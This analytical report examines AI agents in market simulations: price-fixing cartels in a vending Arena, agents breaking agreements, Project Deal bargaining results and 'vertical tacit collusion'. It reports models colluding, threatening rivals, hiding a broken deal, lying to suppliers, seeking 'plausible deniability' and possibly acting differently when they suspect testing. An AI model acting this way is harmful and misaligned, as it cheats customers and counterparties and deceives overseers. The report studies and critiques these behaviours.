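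Buyers gained almost nothing when the agents broke their agreement. Both sellers had cut their price to $2.14, one cent below the agreed floor but still 43 per cent more than they had paid for the drinks. Neither had any reason to cut much further unless the other did.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across the July games, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi and did not tell it for a week, during which Kimi faced low prices from both rivals.

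One reason agreements might last longer in a real market is that the Arena rewards agents for beating each other. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, quotes instructions that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown at the end of the year. If later games used the same instructions, a cartel that raised everyone's profits equally would not have improved any agent's rank, but secretly breaking it would have. A shop owner, by contrast, is usually happy to earn more even if the shop next door does too.

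The other reason is that the game has a fixed last day. Nobody can punish a price cut on that day, so every agent should make one. Since they can all foresee this, they have no reason to keep prices up the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day of the year. Sellers in an open-ended market always have future business to lose.

### Evidence in the agents' own words

Agents that talk can leave plenty of evidence of an agreement, unlike agents that only watch each other's prices. In one game, Claude Opus 4.8 emailed a rival agreeing to coordinate, raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent, and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It also warned another agent that it and an ally had much deeper reserves and would outlast that agent in a price war, then asked it to restore its prices. Opus 4.8 announced this punishment in an email, whereas Tran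 and Yu had to force price cuts to find out whether their agents would punish a price cut.

Breaking an agreement would not be much of a defence. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits the agreement itself, so if Sol had been a human sales manager, proposing the $2.15 floor and getting rivals to accept it would have been enough to violate it. It is less clear whether an agent's promise counts as its owner's. The European Commission's guidelines make a firm responsible for its program, which suggests that it would. Hovenkamp, however, thinks liability depends on what people agreed to, and an owner may never have read the emails. An American court could treat the agent like an employee who fixes prices without telling the boss, but the older cases on pricing software do not settle this.

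Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked. It offered competitors discounts for keeping to retail prices favorable to it, and threatened a price war if they refused. Accepting would have meant agreeing on retail prices with a rival, so the law could treat the arrangement as price fixing even though it looks like an ordinary supply contract.

The evidence may become less clear as agents get more careful. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". The agent's reasoning would show an investigator what an email proposing such an agreement meant, which might be hard to prove from the email alone. A marketplace could therefore require owners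 to keep both. But agents can also coordinate without messages, as Anthropic's earlier pricing game suggested.

Knowing the law did not reliably restrain these agents. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed price floors and dividing up products. That fits the evidence that enforced rules worked better than a written ban, particularly as nobody enforced any rules in the Arena.

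### Successive models behave differently

| Model | Month of the results in 2026 | Collusion with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Some price fixing, but less than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Proposed every cartel in five Arena games |
| GPT-5.5 | June | Accepted none of the proposals in those games |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
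| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Proposed the $2.15 floor, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part |
| GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | September | None |

Earlier models also formed cartels. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed one in the Arena, and Andon Labs found cartels with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Andon Labs also compared two of the models in other internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. Even allowing for that, it sent emails about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

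The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is harder to attribute to chance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no cartels in four Arena games, whereas all six of Opus 5's games had one. If the two models were equally likely to collude, the chance that all six cartels in these ten games would fall in Opus 5's games would be 1 in 210. But the opponents had also changed, since Opus 5 faced a rival that proposed cartels and Opus 5.5 faced two that did not collude. Opponents seem to matter, because GPT-5.5, which turned down every proposal in June, had joined price cartels in earlier games against Opus 4.7. Still, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, so the lack of cartels was not simply because the idea never came up.

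A model's reason for refraining from misconduct also matters. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it usually seemed to do so because of the possible consequences. In one case it called colluding "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. A model like Opus 4.8 may behave well only where it expects misconduct to be caught. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that its limits may have depended on how easily others could detect the behaviour, not on how much harm it would do.

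Collusive models did not earn the most. Fable 5 finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in June, and GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games without colluding, ending with $10,530 on average against about $8,000 for each rival. This is mildly encouraging, because an owner choosing a model for its profits would not necessarily pick one that colludes. But these results only compare sellers within the same game, so they do not show whether all three September sellers would have earned more by fixing prices together.

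These changes also show how quickly a certificate could go out of date. Andon Labs published its results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, two models from the same developer, only 12 days apart.

### Did the agents think it was only a game?

A sceptic could reasonably argue that agents running simulated vending machines tell us little about how agents would run real shops, just as bluffing at poker tells us little about whether someone would lie to their bank. The models often recognised that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.8 went ahead with price coordination because it reasoned that the simulation let agents message competitors and did not list coordination as a violation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

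Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that AI models can. Inc. Russia also reports that the researchers see the Arena as a source of individual observations, not a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

Petersson's reply gives owners good reason to be careful before letting one of these models set their prices, but it does not show how often the model would collude if they did. The same doubt applies to the good results. Opus 5.5 may have refused to collude because it suspected it was being tested, in which case it might be more likely to collude in an ordinary shop.

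Tests with real money would help. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The first businesses include one for funeral programmes and one for translations, and those on display had made few or no sales. The models have little reason to fix prices because their businesses hardly compete for the same customers. A better test of collusion would need several agents selling similar goods to real buyers, and the tester would have to compensate any buyers the agents overcharged.

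### Lying to suppliers

In September, the three models that refused to fix prices all lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made up the number. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

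The lie cut the cost of a soda by 26 per cent. Competition law doesn't cover it, because a buyer misled a seller and there was no agreement between rivals. Customers might have benefited if Opus had passed on some of the saving. The supplier would have to rely on the law on misrepresentation, or ask to see an invoice. So an agent that passes a test for collusion can still treat the people it trades with badly, and a certificate that covers only collusion may give them false confidence.

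### Unequal negotiators in Project Deal

An agent can get the better of someone without lying, just by negotiating better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in December 2025 with 69 of the company's employees, who each had a budget of $100 and let Claude buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Software turned the answers into instructions for the agent, which then posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel. The employees could not step in once trading began.

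The researchers ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and the employees did not know which until they had answered a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later handed over the goods.

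The same people were selling the same things in each copy, so the researchers could see what difference the model made. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
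| Chance that a listed item sells | 7 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |

The average price across all four markets was $20.05, so Opus's advantage was worth about 13 per cent of the average price to a seller and 12 per cent to a buyer. In the real market, the average participant sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At that rate, a person represented by Haiku instead of Opus would lose around $14, on top of the deals Haiku failed to make.

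Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap exaggerates the Haiku buyers' disadvantage because the two groups did not buy the same things; for the same item, the estimated disadvantage is $2.45. The researchers acknowledge that even this may be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

The people with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. They could see the results of all four markets when they answered, so they had a much better chance of noticing a difference than ordinary customers would. Still,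 a survey this small could miss a moderate difference in satisfaction, so it does not prove that people can't tell when their agent bargains badly.

Asking an agent to be tough made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for what they sold, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with. Once the researchers allowed for this, the difference in sale price was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

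Anthropic cites two 2025 studies that only partly agree with these results. Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached similar conclusions about how a model's size affects its bargaining. Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's demographic characteristics and the way they instructed their agents did affect the results. The disagreement may be small, because Project Deal tested one kind of instruction, aggression, on 69 colleagues who were friendly enough to agree to trade with each other, and other instructions could well matter more.

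Unequal skill causes a different kind of harm from a cartel. If Haiku sells a bike for $27 less, the buyer gains the $27 that the seller loses, so the result is more unfair than wasteful. There was some waste, though, because Haiku's users also missed out on deals that would have benefited both sides. The unfairness would be a bigger problem if the stronger agents mostly belonged to large companies and the weaker ones to their customers. Rules against collusion would not help those customers, because nobody would have colluded.

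### Vertical tacit collusion

Platforms and sellers may also each learn to exploit the biases of shoppers' agents at the same time. Affonso (2026) calls this "vertical tacit collusion". It is vertical because a platform and a seller are at different stages of the same sale and do not compete with each other, and tacit because they never agree to anything.

Suppose a shopping agent has to choose between two equally good kettles, one costing $30 and the other $36. The agent tends to favour products that are listed first or have impressive descriptions. The platform controls the order of the list and takes 10 per cent of the price. The seller of the $36 kettle writes its description and earns $10 on each sale after paying the platform.

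| What the businesses do | Chance that the agent picks the $36 kettle | Shopper's average price | Platform's average fee | Dearer seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exploits the agent | 20% | $31.20 | $3.12 | $2.00 |
| Only the seller does | 40% | $32.40 | $3.24 | $4.00 |
| Only the platform does | 40% | $32.40 | $3.24 | $4.00 |
| Both do | 70% | $34.20 | $3.42 | $7.00 |

The platform's program might try different orders and find that listing the more expensive kettle first brings in more fees. The seller's program might try different descriptions and find that an impressive one sells more kettles. Each discovery makes the other more valuable. For example, the description adds $2 to the seller's profit when the kettle is lower in the list, but $3 when it is at the top.

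As in ordinary tacit collusion, both businesses gain from a high price without agreeing on it. But no threat of punishment keeps the price high, because neither business is giving up anything it wants. An audit that forced one of them to stop and watched for the other to retaliate would therefore find nothing.

Competition between platforms might help if shoppers noticed that they were paying too much, but Project Deal suggests that many would not. The most direct remedy is a design constraint on the shopper's own agent. The agent's developer could shuffle each list before the model reads it, so that the order carries no information, and could test whether rewording a description changes the agent's choice. The developer has a good reason to do this because a better shopping agent is easier to sell. A platform that supplies the shopping agent itself would not have that reason.

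Anthropic shares this worry more broadly, warning that businesses may start designing their offers to capture AI agents' attention, much as they have done with human attention online. Businesses may also hide instructions in a listing to make an agent do something its owner doesn't want, which security researchers call prompt injection.

### What carries over to bargaining

The lessons from pricing experiments carry over fairly well to rivals that sell the same goods day after day, whether or not they can talk to each other. They carry over less well to bargaining over a single item, because there is often no competitive price to compare the result with.

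Take the folding bike again, and suppose that the seller would accept as little as $30 and the buyer would pay as much as $100. Any price in between makes both of them better off than no deal. The prices of $38 and $65 both qualify, and nothing in the market makes one of them the right price. The economist John Nash proposed choosing the price p that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

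(100 − p) × (p − 30)

This gives $65, halfway between the two limits. But it is one reasonable way to split the gains, not a price that competition would produce, so a regulator could not fine Haiku's buyer for paying only $38.

The profit index therefore fails here because it has no defined zero point, and any penalty on prices above a benchmark fails too. The regret test hardly works either, because it needs many sales and a bike sells once. The record shows that the buyer accepted $65, but not whether it would have accepted $70.

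Price is also a less reliable sign of collusion when agents negotiate other terms as well. Suppose a supplier charges $100 for delivery in two weeks, and faster delivery would cost it $5 more and be worth an extra $20 to the buyer. If they agree on fast delivery for $112, the supplier gains $7 and the buyer gains $8. An auditor who looked only at prices would see a 12 per cent increase and might suspect collusion, although the buyer got a better deal.

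Other lessons still apply but with less force. Tacit collusion should be harder among agents that meet only once, though it could return if agents kept records of each other's past behaviour or went back to the same few partners. Owners' instructions also seem to matter less, based on Project Deal. Competition between developers weakens because people who don't notice a bad deal have no reason to look for a better agent.

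Being able to trade with someone else still protects people. If the bike's buyer could get a similar one elsewhere for $50, it would pay no more than that, and Nash's formula would give a price of $40 instead of $65. Several interested buyers help a seller in the same way. In one Project Deal market, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and rival bidders raised the price to $65. A marketplace that makes it easy to find another partner therefore limits how much a skilled agent can take, without anyone having to define a fair price.

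Testing agents together is also still useful, but the test has to change. Tran and Yu copied a market and changed one price, while Anthropic changed the models instead. A host that ran both sides' agents could regularly replay a sample of its negotiations with the two models swapped and check whether the gains shift to the side that now has the stronger model. If it kept interviews like those in Project Deal, it would also know what each side had said it would accept. The host could then offer everyone the same model, or at least tell people that the other side had a better one. It would have to guard each side's limits carefully, because an agent that learned the other side's lowest acceptable price could take almost all of the gains for its owner.
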